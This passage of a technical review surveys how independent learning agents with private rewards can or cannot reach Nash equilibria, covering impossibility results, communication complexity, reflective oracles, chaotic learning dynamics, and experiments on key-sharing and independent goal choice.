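| **γ** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **α** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **β** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The only pure equilibrium is for both to play γ. In every cell, at least one player is making a best response. That player can't risk moving, because in another game with the same payoffs for it, the current cell would be the only pure equilibrium. So if neither plays γ, at most one of them moves, and they can't both switch to γ at once. If one already plays γ, the other's current action is also a best response, so it doesn't move, and play that starts outside the equilibrium never reaches it.

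A second round of memory solves the problem with a very simple rule:

- If everyone played the same actions in the last two rounds, and your own action was a best response, play it again.
- Otherwise, choose an action at random, with equal probabilities.

If the players play the same joint action twice in a row, each player runs its own test. If the joint action is a pure equilibrium, they all pass and repeat it forever. Otherwise, at least one player fails and starts randomising, and the search continues. If the game has a pure equilibrium, there is some chance from any position of reaching one and repeating it within three rounds, so the players eventually do so with probability 1. The repetition is a public signal that lets everyone test at the same moment. Each player learns that the others are willing to continue, but not what their rewards are.

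For mixed equilibria, the 2006 paper replaces the repeated action with a repeated pattern. Each player checks whether everyone has just played the same block of K rounds twice. If so, the player continues the block when their own action frequencies in it are close to a best response to the others' frequencies. The players' long-run frequencies then settle at an approximate equilibrium. For the probabilities in each round to converge too, players need a more flexible finite memory than a window on recent play.

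These rules show what is possible, but they are impractical in large games. A game with ten players, two actions each and one pure equilibrium has 1,024 joint actions, so the two-round rule takes about a million rounds on average to play the equilibrium twice in a row. For the three-player mismatching game, with a tolerance of 0.1, the paper's general formula gives blocks of 60 rounds. The chance that three players choosing at random repeat such a block is about 1 in 10⁵⁴.

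Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), reviewing work on uncoupled learning in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, report that a player who observes only its own payoffs, and not the others' actions, can still take part in a search that reaches approximate equilibria. But Babichenko proved that no single "completely uncoupled" rule of this kind can lead to a pure equilibrium in almost every game that has one.

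### The price in time

A better rule might search faster, but how much faster is limited by communication complexity, the number of bits that people with separate private information must exchange to solve a problem. Suppose that Alice knows one player's payoffs, Bob knows the other's, and they want to find an equilibrium. They could simulate any uncoupled rule by telling each other their actions in each round. With N possible actions, sending each one takes only about log N bits. So if finding an equilibrium requires a long exchange, every uncoupled rule must be slow. The converse also holds, up to a logarithmic factor.

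Hart and Mansour showed in 2010 that finding a pure or an exact Nash equilibrium can take communication that grows exponentially with the number of players. This left open whether agents could quickly reach an approximate equilibrium, which would be good enough for most purposes. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, proved that in the worst case they can't. For some constant ε > 0, n players with two actions each need at least 2^(εn) bits of communication to find a point where no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. This holds even if a small fraction of the players are exempt from that condition. For two players with N actions each, the bound is N^ε.

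These bounds hold even if every player has unlimited computing power and knows its own payoffs perfectly. Unlike most results about computational difficulty, they don't depend on unproved conjectures. Correlated equilibria require much less communication, since players can find even an exact one with communication that grows only polynomially in n. Checking a proposed Nash equilibrium requires even less, because each player need only report whether it would gain by deviating. The difficulty is in finding a Nash equilibrium when the information that defines it is scattered among the players.

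The bounds apply to the worst games and matter most when there are many players. Two agents with a handful of actions could send each other their payoff tables in a short message. Even with many actions, finding a rough approximation of an equilibrium can take little communication. Babichenko and Rubinstein cite a two-player protocol after which neither player can gain more than about 0.38 by changing strategy, and its communication grows only as a power of log N.

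Publishing the rewards would remove the need to communicate, but equilibria could still be hard to find in large games. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) considers the rule "go directly to a fixed Nash equilibrium", which converges in every game from every starting point. The paper shows that computing a single step of this rule is as hard as computing the equilibrium itself. That problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless every problem in the class PPAD has one, which computer scientists generally doubt.

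### Learners with extra internal variables

Hart and Mas-Colell's 2003 theorem covers learners whose only variable is their current strategy. Jeff Shamma and co-workers found that adding a few more variables makes a large difference. In these higher-order dynamics, an agent keeps auxiliary variables that track its payoffs over time. The rule remains uncoupled because each agent uses only its own payoffs.

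An anticipating agent, for example, keeps a running average z of its payoffs p. The gap between p and z indicates how fast the payoffs are changing, and so gives a rough forecast of what they will be a time γ from now. The agent then responds to the forecast instead of the current payoffs. If all three players in the mismatching game did this with perfect estimates of the rate of change, each eigenvalue λ of gradient play would become λ/(1 − γλ). The pair that made play spiral outwards now has the real part

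(0.5 − γ)/(1 − γ + γ²),

which is negative when γ is greater than 0.5. Players who look far enough ahead spiral inwards to the equilibrium. In the terms of the proof, a player's strategy still has no direct effect on its own speed, but the auxiliary variables add diagonal entries of their own to the Jacobian, and these can be negative.

Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, generalised this to games in which payoffs come from pairwise interactions. If such a game has an isolated equilibrium in which every player gives every action some probability, then some higher-order version of gradient play converges to it from nearby, and also converges in games with slightly different payoffs. In one simulation of the mismatching game, all three players reached equilibrium when only one used a filtered form of anticipation. Toonsi and Shamma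 (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, extended the result to finite games in general and to agents that see only the payoff they receive in each round. Such agents converge with positive probability.

These theorems guarantee a working rule for each game, but no single rule works for all games. In their 2023 paper, Toonsi and Shamma showed that any linear higher-order gradient rule that reaches equilibrium in the mismatching game stops converging when player 1's payoffs are multiplied by some constant, even though this changes neither the player's preferences nor the equilibrium. In the idealised calculation above, with γ = 1, cutting player 1's payoffs to less than an eighth of their original size is enough. This is a problem for agents with self-generated rewards, because separate designers have no reason to choose the same scale.

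The later paper has a more general example with four players and two games, in which each player has the same payoff matrix in both games. In the first game, player 1's payoff depends on player 2, player 2's on player 3, player 3's on player 4, and player 4's on player 1. In the second, players 1 and 4 affect each other, and so do players 2 and 3. Both games have the same fully mixed equilibrium, but under mild conditions no higher-order rule is stable there in both games. This is because the two Jacobians differ by an odd number of column swaps, so their determinants have opposite signs, but stable matrices of the same size have determinants of the same sign. An agent that knows its own payoff matrix, but not whose actions affect its payoff, therefore can't tell which rule it needs.

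The theorems also provide no method for agents to find the right rule. A designer who knew the whole game could work it out, but the agents would then be relying on the designer's knowledge of everyone's payoffs.

Some equilibria can be reached only by learners that behave badly in other settings. Suppose that two players get 1 each for choosing the same action and 0 otherwise. The game has two equilibria where they agree and a third where both toss a coin and average only 0.5. Toonsi and Shamma built a pair of learners that converge to the coin-tossing equilibrium from nearby. When they gave the first learner a constant payoff of 1 for its first action and 0 for its second, it ended up choosing the second. They proved that, for a wide class of learning rules, reaching this equilibrium always requires learners with this kind of internal instability. In zero-sum games, stable learners can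 reach the mixed equilibria. Learners lose nothing by missing the coin-tossing equilibrium, since both players get more when they agree.

### Learning to predict the others

Agents can also reach equilibrium by predicting what the others will do and planning their best responses. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players in an infinitely repeated game who know their own payoffs but not one another's. Each player starts with a belief about the others' strategies for the whole game, updates it by Bayes' rule during play, and always does what is best given its current belief. The players don't need the common prior that Harsanyi assumed, but their beliefs must contain a "grain of truth", which means that each belief gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually follow.

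If the beliefs have a grain of truth, the players' predictions eventually become accurate, and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. This is because if a Bayesian player's belief gave the true strategies a probability of w, the expected errors of its forecasts, measured by relative entropy and summed over the whole game, are at most ln(1/w). For a probability of one in a thousand, the limit is about 6.9, so the errors must shrink towards zero. Players who predict each other accurately may still not know each other's rewards.

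The repeated prisoner's dilemma is one case where this works. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some round t, or until someone defects, and will defect from then on. The player doesn't know t, but gives some probability to every value, including never. Its best response is to cooperate up to a round of its own choosing and then defect, which is a strategy of the same form. Each player therefore gives some probability to the strategy the other actually uses.

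In general, beliefs like these are hard to find, because a player's best response depends on its belief, and the other player's belief has to include that best response. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) calls this the grain of truth problem, which is to construct beliefs for all the players that give nonzero probability to one another's optimal strategies. Widening the beliefs doesn't automatically help. If a player considers every strategy that a computer program could follow, no program can compute the best response to that belief, so the player's own strategy falls outside the set it considers.

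Nachbar (1997) studied a large class of repeated games in which each player can learn to predict a varied set of opposing strategies, and the two players' sets are equally varied. He proved that a player's best response then falls outside the set that its opponent can learn to predict, so players who optimise become unpredictable to each other.

Foster and Young (2001) proved, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, that in some games with private payoffs, players' forecasts of each other remain substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time, whatever learning rule they use. One such game is matching pennies, in which one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, with a small private random amount added to each payoff. The first player is willing to randomise only if it expects the second to play heads with one exact probability,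 which depends on the first player's payoffs. Any other forecast gives it a definite best choice. But an opponent that has learned to predict that choice will change its own play to exploit it, which makes the first player's forecast wrong. As in the mismatching game, a player's equilibrium mixture depends on its rival's payoffs, and its own reward gives it no incentive to play that mixture.

The main reply to the grain of truth problem uses a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle, described in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). Two programs can't predict each other by simulation, because each would have to simulate the other simulating it, without end. A reflective oracle instead answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", even about programs that consult the same oracle. This could lead to a contradiction if a program queries the oracle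 about whether it will itself probably output 1, and then does the opposite. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and neither answer counts as wrong. The paper proves that such an oracle exists.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this device in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Their agents consider every environment that a program with access to the oracle could compute. The key step, set out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), is that the best policy for such an agent can itself be computed with the oracle. Each agent therefore considers it possible that its environment contains other agents of the same kind, so all of them have a grain of truth. The 2025 paper extends the construction to any computable game played in successive moves, including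 games whose rules the players don't know. It also covers players who use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current belief and acts as though it were true.

This result shows that consistent beliefs exist for a very rich class of players, which the earlier objections had put in doubt. It is much less useful to agents that have to learn in practice. The strategies are only limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce approximations that eventually settle on the right answer but can't detect when they have settled. The players must also consult the same oracle, whose random answers make their strategies consistent with one another. Two robots from unrelated laboratories would need such a shared source of consistent predictions, and their private rewards don't provide one.

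## When does learning stay stable in partially observable Markov games?

The impossibility theorem for uncoupled dynamics concerns agents that repeatedly play one game with fixed payoffs. In a partially observable Markov game, an agent's learning problem can shift for more reasons. The first is that the other agents change their policies. Etesami (2026) points out in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* that this happens even if the environment's transition probabilities never change. For example, a delivery robot might learn that the left corridor is fast because its partner uses the right one. When the partner switches sides, what the robot has learned is out of date.

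The second reason is that each agent sees only part of the state. If the robot can't see its partner and the left corridor becomes slow, it can't tell whether the partner has moved or a door has jammed. The third reason is that an agent's self-generated reward may change during training.

### When the reward itself changes

Suppose an agent gives itself a novelty bonus of 1/√n on its n-th visit to a room, while a charging station next door always gives a reward of 0.3. The room gives the larger reward up to the eleventh visit, and the station does from the twelfth. The agent then prefers the station, although the building hasn't changed, and a second agent that had learned to meet it in the room will wait there alone. Because the rewards change while the agents learn, theorems that assume a fixed reward function Rᵢ(s, a) don't directly apply.

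One way to restore a fixed reward function is to include the visit counts in the state. The twelfth visit to the room then always gives a reward of 0.29. But the counts only go up, so the agent never returns to the same enlarged state, and learning theorems usually apply only when agents visit each state many times. The counts are also private, so the other agents see a smaller share of the enlarged state than of the original.

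This method works better for a homeostatic reward, such as one for keeping an energy level near a set point. Energy rises and falls, so the same levels recur. The reward is a fixed function of the environment and the energy level. The only new difficulty for the other agents is that they can't see that level.

The novelty bonus fades with repeated visits. The bonuses from 100 visits total 18.6, an average of 0.19 per visit, and over 10,000 visits the average falls to 0.02. An agent that also has a fixed reward therefore ends up in a nearly fixed game. If novelty is the only reward any agent has, all the agents end up almost indifferent between the places they have explored. Reaching an equilibrium then means very little, because nearly any behaviour in those places is close to one.

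### How the agents' payoffs are related

Even when rewards are fixed, learning may never settle down. Whether it does depends partly on how the agents' payoffs are related. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, studied this in randomly generated two-player games where each player had 50 possible moves. They drew the payoffs from a normal distribution and set the correlation Γ between the players' payoffs for the same outcome. At Γ = −1 one player wins whatever the other loses, at Γ = 0 their payoffs are unrelated, and at Γ = 1 they are identical.

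Each player keeps a score Qᵢ for every move i and updates it after each step:

Qᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − α)Qᵢ(t) + the average payoff of move i against the opponent's current strategy.

The player chooses move i with probability proportional to exp(βQᵢ), where Qᵢ is the move's score. The parameter α sets how fast the player forgets, and β sets how strongly it favours moves with high scores. Players use only their own payoffs, so the rule is uncoupled.

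The 2013 journal version distinguishes three kinds of behaviour: convergence to a unique fixed point, a very large number of stable fixed points, and chaos. Which one occurs depends on the payoff correlation and on the players' memory, which is long when α is small compared with β:

| Payoffs | Short memory | Long memory |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed (Γ below 0) | One fixed point | Cycles or chaos |
| Unrelated (Γ near 0) | One fixed point | Cycles or chaos |
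| Aligned (Γ above 0) | One fixed point | Many fixed points |

In the chaotic games, the players' strategies keep changing and never repeat. In one example, a move had a probability as low as 10⁻⁷² for long periods and then briefly became very likely. The most complicated chaos occurred at about Γ = −0.6 rather than at Γ = 0, and Galla and Farmer say they don't understand why. In two-player games with exactly opposed payoffs, chaos appears only in the limit where players forget nothing.

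Convergence to a single fixed point is of limited use. At a fixed point, Qᵢ equals the average payoff of move i divided by α, so the player chooses i with probability proportional to exp(β/α × average payoff). With a short memory, β/α is small and the player chooses all its moves almost equally often, whatever their payoffs. Play is stable partly because the players hardly respond to their rewards, and the fixed point is generally not a Nash equilibrium.

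In the same formula, multiplying all of a player's payoffs by some number has the same effect as multiplying β by it. A reward that shrinks to a tenth of its size therefore moves the players towards the region with one fixed point, while a growing reward can move them into chaos. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (2025) covers a related case with two equal groups of agents, one learning three times as fast as the other. Raising both learning rates by the same factor takes play from a fixed point to instability or chaos.

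Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, found that the range of parameters for which learning converges to a single fixed point shrinks towards nothing as the number of players grows. With more players, games with opposed payoffs become chaotic over a wider range of memory lengths, and games with aligned payoffs more often have many fixed points. With three or more players, even zero-sum games are chaotic for a range of finite memory lengths. Games with very many players are impractical to simulate, since even ten players with ten moves each would need 100 billion random payoffs. The result for those games therefore rests on an approximate calculation for games with very many moves.

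*Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports that learning can be chaotic even when each player has only two moves. Non-convergence is more likely in large, competitive games. In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2019) trace this to best-reply cycles. In matching pennies, for example, the first player switches to match the second, the second switches to avoid the match, and so on. They found that these cycles dominate in complicated competitive games and predict when six well-known learning algorithms fail to converge.

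Internal rewards that two designers wrote independently might resemble the case Γ = 0, where long-memory learners are often unstable. The comparison is rough because real tasks have structure that random payoffs lack. For example, two robots with unrelated goals would usually both prefer not to collide.

### Decentralised learners with guarantees

Some decentralised learners are guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in Markov games with fixed rewards if every agent sees the full state. In V-learning (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021), each agent estimates the value of each state rather than of each joint action. In every state, it picks its action with an adversarial bandit algorithm, which chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and works even if those payoffs change unpredictably, as they do when the other agents are learning. Each agent needs only the state, its own actions and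 its own rewards.

In two-player zero-sum Markov games, V-learning finds an approximate Nash equilibrium. With more players and arbitrary rewards, it finds an approximate correlated equilibrium or, in fewer episodes, a coarse correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, no agent gains by disobeying its signal after seeing it, as with drivers at a traffic light. A coarse correlated equilibrium is weaker because it only requires that no agent gains by deciding to ignore the signals before seeing its own, so an agent might still gain by disobeying a particular signal.

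V-learning needs on the order of H⁵SA/ε² episodes to find a coarse correlated equilibrium with error ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in an episode, S is the number of states, and A is the largest number of actions that any one agent has. The number of episodes doesn't grow exponentially with the number of agents, because the bound depends on A rather than on the number of joint actions. For ten agents with ten actions each, A is 10, while the number of joint actions is ten billion.

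Policy gradient methods, in which each agent adjusts its policy in the direction that raises its own expected reward, have a stronger guarantee in a smaller class of games. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) proved in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* that independent learners using such methods converge to a Nash equilibrium in any Markov potential game. A Markov potential game extends the potential game from actions to policies. When one agent changes its policy, a function Φ changes by exactly as much as that agent's expected reward.

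A potential game doesn't require identical or public rewards. The corridor task described earlier is an example with only one state. Let jᵢ be 1 if agent i joins and 0 if it stays out. Agent i's payoff is then (vᵢ − 1)jᵢ + j₁j₂, and

Φ = (v₁ − 1)j₁ + (v₂ − 1)j₂ + j₁j₂

is a potential whatever the private values v₁ and v₂ are, provided they stay fixed during training. Two agents with values of 1.2 and −0.3 disagree about whether to clear the corridor, but they can still learn their way to an equilibrium without finding out each other's values.

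The equilibrium may be poor. If both values are 0.4, joining together and staying out together are both equilibria. Both agents prefer joining together, but the potential Φ is higher when they stay out (0) than when they join (−0.2).

It can also be hard to tell whether a Markov game has a potential. Leonardos and colleagues show that a game may lack one even if every state is a potential game on its own. Conversely, a Markov potential game can include states where the agents' immediate interests are exactly opposed.

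A more recent algorithm needs even less information about the other agents. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) proves that agents can converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium using only the payoffs they receive, without seeing opponents' actions or having a model of the environment. The proof covers two-agent zero-sum games and identical-interest games with any number of agents, but most pairs of self-generated rewards would fall in neither class.

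### Independent learning without regret

An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by following the best fixed policy against the same behaviour by the others. When agents play a one-shot game repeatedly, simple algorithms such as regret matching make each agent's average regret shrink towards zero, so their average joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) proved in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* that this guarantee doesn't carry over to Markov games in general.

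They proved three versions of the result:

- With two players, no polynomial-time algorithm can give every agent vanishing regret if the agents use Markov policies, which depend only on the current state. This relies on the usual assumption that PPAD problems are hard.
- With three players, the same is true even if policies can depend on the whole history, under a slightly stronger assumption.
- If the game is unknown, any algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the number of players. This needs no unproved assumption.

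The proof shows that an algorithm that quickly gave every agent low regret could be used to find an approximate Nash equilibrium. Such an algorithm would produce a short list of joint policies in which the agents randomise independently, and playing a policy chosen at random from the list would be an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. Foster and colleagues build a Markov game around an ordinary two-player game so that anyone with this list could efficiently compute an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game. If finding that equilibrium is hard, finding the list must be hard too.

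V-learning avoids this problem because the agents don't have low regret while they learn. After training, they construct a coarse correlated equilibrium from their past policies, using shared random bits to coordinate what they play. Two agents could share these bits without revealing anything about their rewards, but they would have to agree on a source for them.

The first two results hold even if the algorithm's designer knows the whole game, and all three hold even if one central program controls every agent. So private rewards don't cause the difficulty, but they rule out one way around it. With a small, fixed number of agents, a central learner can use a moderate number of episodes to estimate the entire game, including every agent's rewards, and then compute good policies, though the computation may be slow. The agents would have to disclose their rewards to the central learner.

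### Seeing only part of the state

An agent that sees only part of the state may have to act on its whole history, which makes planning intractable in the worst case even for one agent. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, note that when there are several agents, different observations can also lead them to inconsistent beliefs about the same situation. Earlier methods with guarantees dealt with this by centralising the learning or having the agents share information, but the complexity of these methods grows exponentially with the number of agents.

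Jordan and Kamgarpour instead found conditions under which agents can learn without communicating. No agent's actions may affect another agent's state or observations, so the agents interact only through their rewards. The rewards must also have a potential function. The last condition is filter stability, which means old information becomes irrelevant at a steady rate. If two agents start with different beliefs about a hidden state, the distance between their beliefs shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each time they take the same action and make the same observation.

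If the distance halves at each step, seven steps reduce it to less than 1% of its original size. An agent can then base its policy on only its last few actions and observations. With two possible actions and two possible observations per step, there are 4⁷, or 16,384, sequences of seven steps. Greater accuracy requires longer sequences, and there are about 268 million sequences of 14 steps. Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that their learners reach an approximate Nash equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial time but much faster than exponential. This time does not grow exponentially with the number of players. The proof also requires the agents' training to cover the relevant histories well enough. In simulations of a shared radio channel and a cooperative grid world, the learners converged, and longer histories brought them closer to an equilibrium of the true game.

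Etesami's algorithm doesn't require the rewards to have a potential. Each agent again controls its own state, as a wireless device controls its own battery, but its reward may depend in any way on everyone's states and actions. Each agent sees only its own state, actions and payoffs, though it sees its state exactly, unlike Jordan and Kamgarpour's agents. It doesn't know in advance how its actions affect its state.

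After T steps, each agent's average regret is on the order of 1/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the agents' joint play is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. This is consistent with Foster and colleagues' theorem because the agents can't affect one another's states and Etesami compares each agent only with fixed policies that depend on its current state.

Etesami needs an additional condition, variational stability, to guarantee an approximate Nash equilibrium. Roughly, it requires that if each agent changes its policy in the direction that improves its own reward, the combined change points towards the equilibrium, whatever joint policy the agents start from. This depends on all the agents' rewards together, so an agent that knows only its own reward can't check whether the condition holds.

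### Hidden gifts

A small experiment shows how learning can fail even when agents have almost no conflict of interest. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), Malenfant and Richards put two agents in a four-by-four grid with a locked door for each agent but only one key. An agent gets 0.5 for opening its own door. If the agents open both doors within 150 steps, each gets another 1.0. To earn this shared reward, the agent that uses the key first has to drop it for the other.

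Each agent sees only the nine squares around it. When an agent finds the key, it can't tell whether the other agent has already used the key and left it there. Malenfant and Richards use the term "hidden gift" for an act like leaving the key, which helps another agent without that agent's knowledge. They named the task after Manitokan, an Indigenous practice on the North American plains of leaving goods at effigies for others to use.

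They trained each of nine algorithms ten times, for 10,000 episodes in 32 parallel environments. Some, such as QMIX and MAPPO, pool information from both agents during training, while others train each agent separately. By the end, all nine opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random, which did so in only a few per cent of episodes. MAPPO and two related methods, IPPO and SAF, did learn to open individual doors, but QMIX and several other methods that pool the agents' values or rewards mostly stopped opening even those.

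Agents have little reason to learn to drop the key. If the second agent would go on to open its door with probability q, dropping the key is worth about q to the first agent, ignoring discounting. Early in training q might be 0.03, so the expected gain is 0.03, while an agent that drops the key too early can lose the 0.5 for its own door. And if the first agent keeps the key, the second never gets to practise opening its door, so q stays low.

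Malenfant and Richards gave some of the agents more information. Giving each agent information about whether its door was open and whether it held the key didn't help. Giving each agent its own last action did help, but only for a plain policy gradient method that trained each agent separately. COMA, MAPPO and QMIX still failed. In longer runs of about 26,000 episodes, the plain method's plotted success rates reached up to roughly 60% but varied a lot during training.

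The order of the actions seems to matter. Agents that saw their last eight actions did about as well as agents that saw only the last one, but when Malenfant and Richards shuffled the eight actions, the agents' success fell almost to zero. Remembering its own recent actions may help an agent connect the shared reward with having dropped the key earlier.

Giving agents a bonus for dropping the key after opening their own door sped up learning, but penalising them for holding on to it made them avoid the key altogether. With only individual rewards, the agents never learned to share the key, and with only the shared reward they rarely did.

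Malenfant and Richards tried to make learning more stable by correcting the policy gradient for the shared reward's dependence on the other agent's changing policy. A version called self-correction, which uses only the agent's own policy, produced the least variable results. Its results also varied less than those of LOLA, an older method in which each agent accounts for its partner's learning and needs access to its partner's policy. Self-correction requires an agent to know which part of its reward is shared and which is individual. Malenfant and Richards argue that an agent can use its own policy in place of its partner's because both have the same optimal policy, but this would generally not be true of agents with different private rewards.

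## What happens when each agent also chooses its own goals?

In the hidden-gift task, each agent's reward function stayed the same throughout training. An autotelic agent's reward changes with each goal it draws, and its partner doesn't know which goal that is. Nisioti and colleagues, who defined the Dec-IMSAP, describe their study as the first of autotelic agents exploring goals together under decentralised training.

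They illustrate the difficulty with a room of three doors. Each door has two locks, and each lock needs a key of its own colour, so an agent carrying one key can't open a door alone. Suppose the first agent chooses the red-green door and picks up the red key, while the second chooses the blue-green door and picks up the green key. Together they can open only the red-green door, so the first agent gets its reward and the second gets nothing, even though it fetched a key that its own door needs. The second agent can't tell whether it made a mistake or its partner wanted a different door.

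Earlier methods for agents with many goals avoided this problem because a supervisor chose the goals. *CM3* (2018), for example, trained agents in stages on tasks such as merging traffic lanes, and learned a "credit function" that estimates the value of an action for a given goal. Colas and colleagues point out that designers can often make a method with external goals autotelic by moving the goal generator inside the agent. With two agents, this change replaces one external generator with two internal ones, whose goals may not match.

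### Two agents and six landmarks

Nisioti and colleagues put two agents in a simulated room with six coloured landmarks on its walls. Each agent observes its distance and angle to the walls, the landmarks and the other agent, and controls its forward force and turning speed. *Intrinsically-Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (Masquil, Nisioti and Hamon, 2022), an earlier version of the study, describes the set-up in more detail.

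There are 21 possible goals. Six are individual goals, which each require an agent to be at a particular landmark. The other 15 are cooperative goals, one for every pair of landmarks, and require an agent at each of the two. Either agent can fill any position, so an agent can achieve an individual goal when its partner reaches the landmark. A cooperative goal gives a reward of 1 and an individual goal gives 1/β. In the main experiment β is 2, so the reward for an individual goal is 0.5. An agent that has received its reward stops moving but stays in the room until its partner finishes or the episode reaches 500 steps.

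During training, each agent draws its goal from the list with equal probability and cannot see its partner's goal or reward. It learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. In the tests, the researchers assign both agents the same randomly chosen goal. The researchers compare this setup to a company that lets cleaning robots explore its offices unsupervised and later asks them to do specific jobs, some of which, such as carrying a heavy table, need more than one robot.

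The study compared these independent agents with two other groups. In the centralised group, one draw set the same goal for both agents in every episode. In the half-aligned group, the agents shared a goal in this way in half the episodes and drew separately in the rest. The study trained each group 20 times with different random seeds.

### How often two free choices fit together

Two agents with 21 goals each can draw 441 combinations. In 15 of these, or 3.4%, they draw the same cooperative goal. Since two agents can occupy only two landmarks, they can satisfy both goals at once only if the goals involve no more than two landmarks between them:

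| Goals drawn | Combinations | Both can be satisfied at once |
|---|---|---|
| Both individual | 36 | 36 |
| One individual, one cooperative | 180 | 60 |
| Both cooperative | 225 | 15 |
| Total | 441 | 111 (25%) |

In the second row, the individual goal must be one of the two landmarks in the cooperative goal. With three landmarks, there are only three individual and three cooperative goals. The agents can satisfy both goals at once in 24 of 36 combinations (67%).

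The odds are worse for an agent that has drawn a cooperative goal. Only three of its partner's 21 possible goals are compatible with it (the same cooperative goal and the two individual goals it contains), which gives a 14% chance of a match. Independent agents would also rarely practise any particular cooperative goal together. In 10,000 episodes, they would both pursue a given pair of landmarks about 23 times, compared with about 476 times for centralised agents. Matching goals become even rarer as the number of landmarks grows. With ten landmarks, there would be 55 goals, and independent agents would share a cooperative goal in 1.5% of episodes.

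The 25% includes only combinations of goals that the agents can satisfy at the same moment. They could satisfy some others in turn, because an agent stays where it is after earning its reward. Suppose the first agent wants landmarks 1 and 2 and the second wants 2 and 3. If the first stands on 2 while the second stands on 1, the first earns its reward and stays there. The second can then walk to 3 and earn its own. By this reasoning, only the 90 combinations of cooperative goals with no landmark in common (20%) are impossible. But agents that don't know each other's goals would need luck to reach the right positions in the right order.

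### What independent choice costs

The independent agents did worse in the tests than agents that had often trained on the same goal:

| Training | Episodes with the same cooperative goal (calculated) | Test reward | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3% | 0.8277 ± 0.0436 | 0.72 |
| Half-aligned | 37% | 0.9133 ± 0.0027 | 0.81 |
| Centralised | 71% | 0.9166 | 0.92 |

The first column of figures shows each group's goal alignment, the share of training episodes in which both agents pursue the same cooperative goal. Even the centralised agents reach only 71%, because the goal drawn for both agents is an individual one in the other episodes.

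Independent agents earned about 10% less reward than centralised agents and took longer to complete the tasks. The half-aligned agents closed 96% of the reward gap, so agents did not need to share a goal in every episode to earn nearly as much as the centralised agents. The half-aligned agents were still slower than the centralised ones.

The absolute scores are hard to interpret. If the tests used all 21 goals equally often and gave a reward of 0.5 for individual goals, perfect agents would average 18/21, or 0.857, but the half-aligned and centralised agents scored higher. The tests may have included a larger share of cooperative goals. With five cooperative goals for every individual one, for example, the maximum would be 11/12, which is almost exactly the centralised score. Or the scores may be on a different scale, since Masquil and colleagues divided rewards by the maximum that centralised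 agents could achieve. Either way, the ranking holds if every group took the same test.

The agents must share a goal and also avoid going to the same landmark. Nisioti and colleagues found that the agents mostly avoided this by specialising, with each partner usually going to a different landmark of the pair. The specialisation score is the share of tests in which an agent went to its preferred landmark of the pair. A score of 0.5 means the agent had no preference, and 1 means it always went to the same landmark.

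Independent agents have little incentive to specialise. Suppose an agent wants landmarks 1 and 2, and its partner always goes to landmark 2 when they share this goal, so the agent should learn to go to landmark 1. For every other cooperative goal, suppose the partner is equally likely to go to either landmark. If the agent decides where to go at the start of the episode, going to landmark 1 earns the reward in 4 cases out of 21 on average, and going to landmark 2 earns it in 3. The difference comes entirely from the one case in which they share the goal. For centralised agents, the right choice always earns the reward and the wrong choice never does.

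### Unknown goals or incompatible goals?

Independent agents might do badly because an agent that gets no reward can't tell whether it acted badly or its partner had an incompatible goal. Or they might spend too many episodes on combinations of goals that can't succeed, and so get too little useful practice.

Nisioti and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by letting each agent see both goals, which were still drawn independently. These "both-goals" agents learned which combinations were infeasible, and gave very low value estimates when two cooperative goals had no landmark in common. They also learned to exploit partial overlaps. In one run, agent 0 tended to go to landmark 1 when its goal was landmarks 1 and 3. Agent 1 had learned to predict a high reward in that situation if its own goal included landmark 1 and most of the others, since it could leave landmark 1 to agent 0.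 Yet the both-goals agents scored about the same in the tests as ordinary independent agents. Nisioti and colleagues concluded that the main problem was the number of infeasible episodes.

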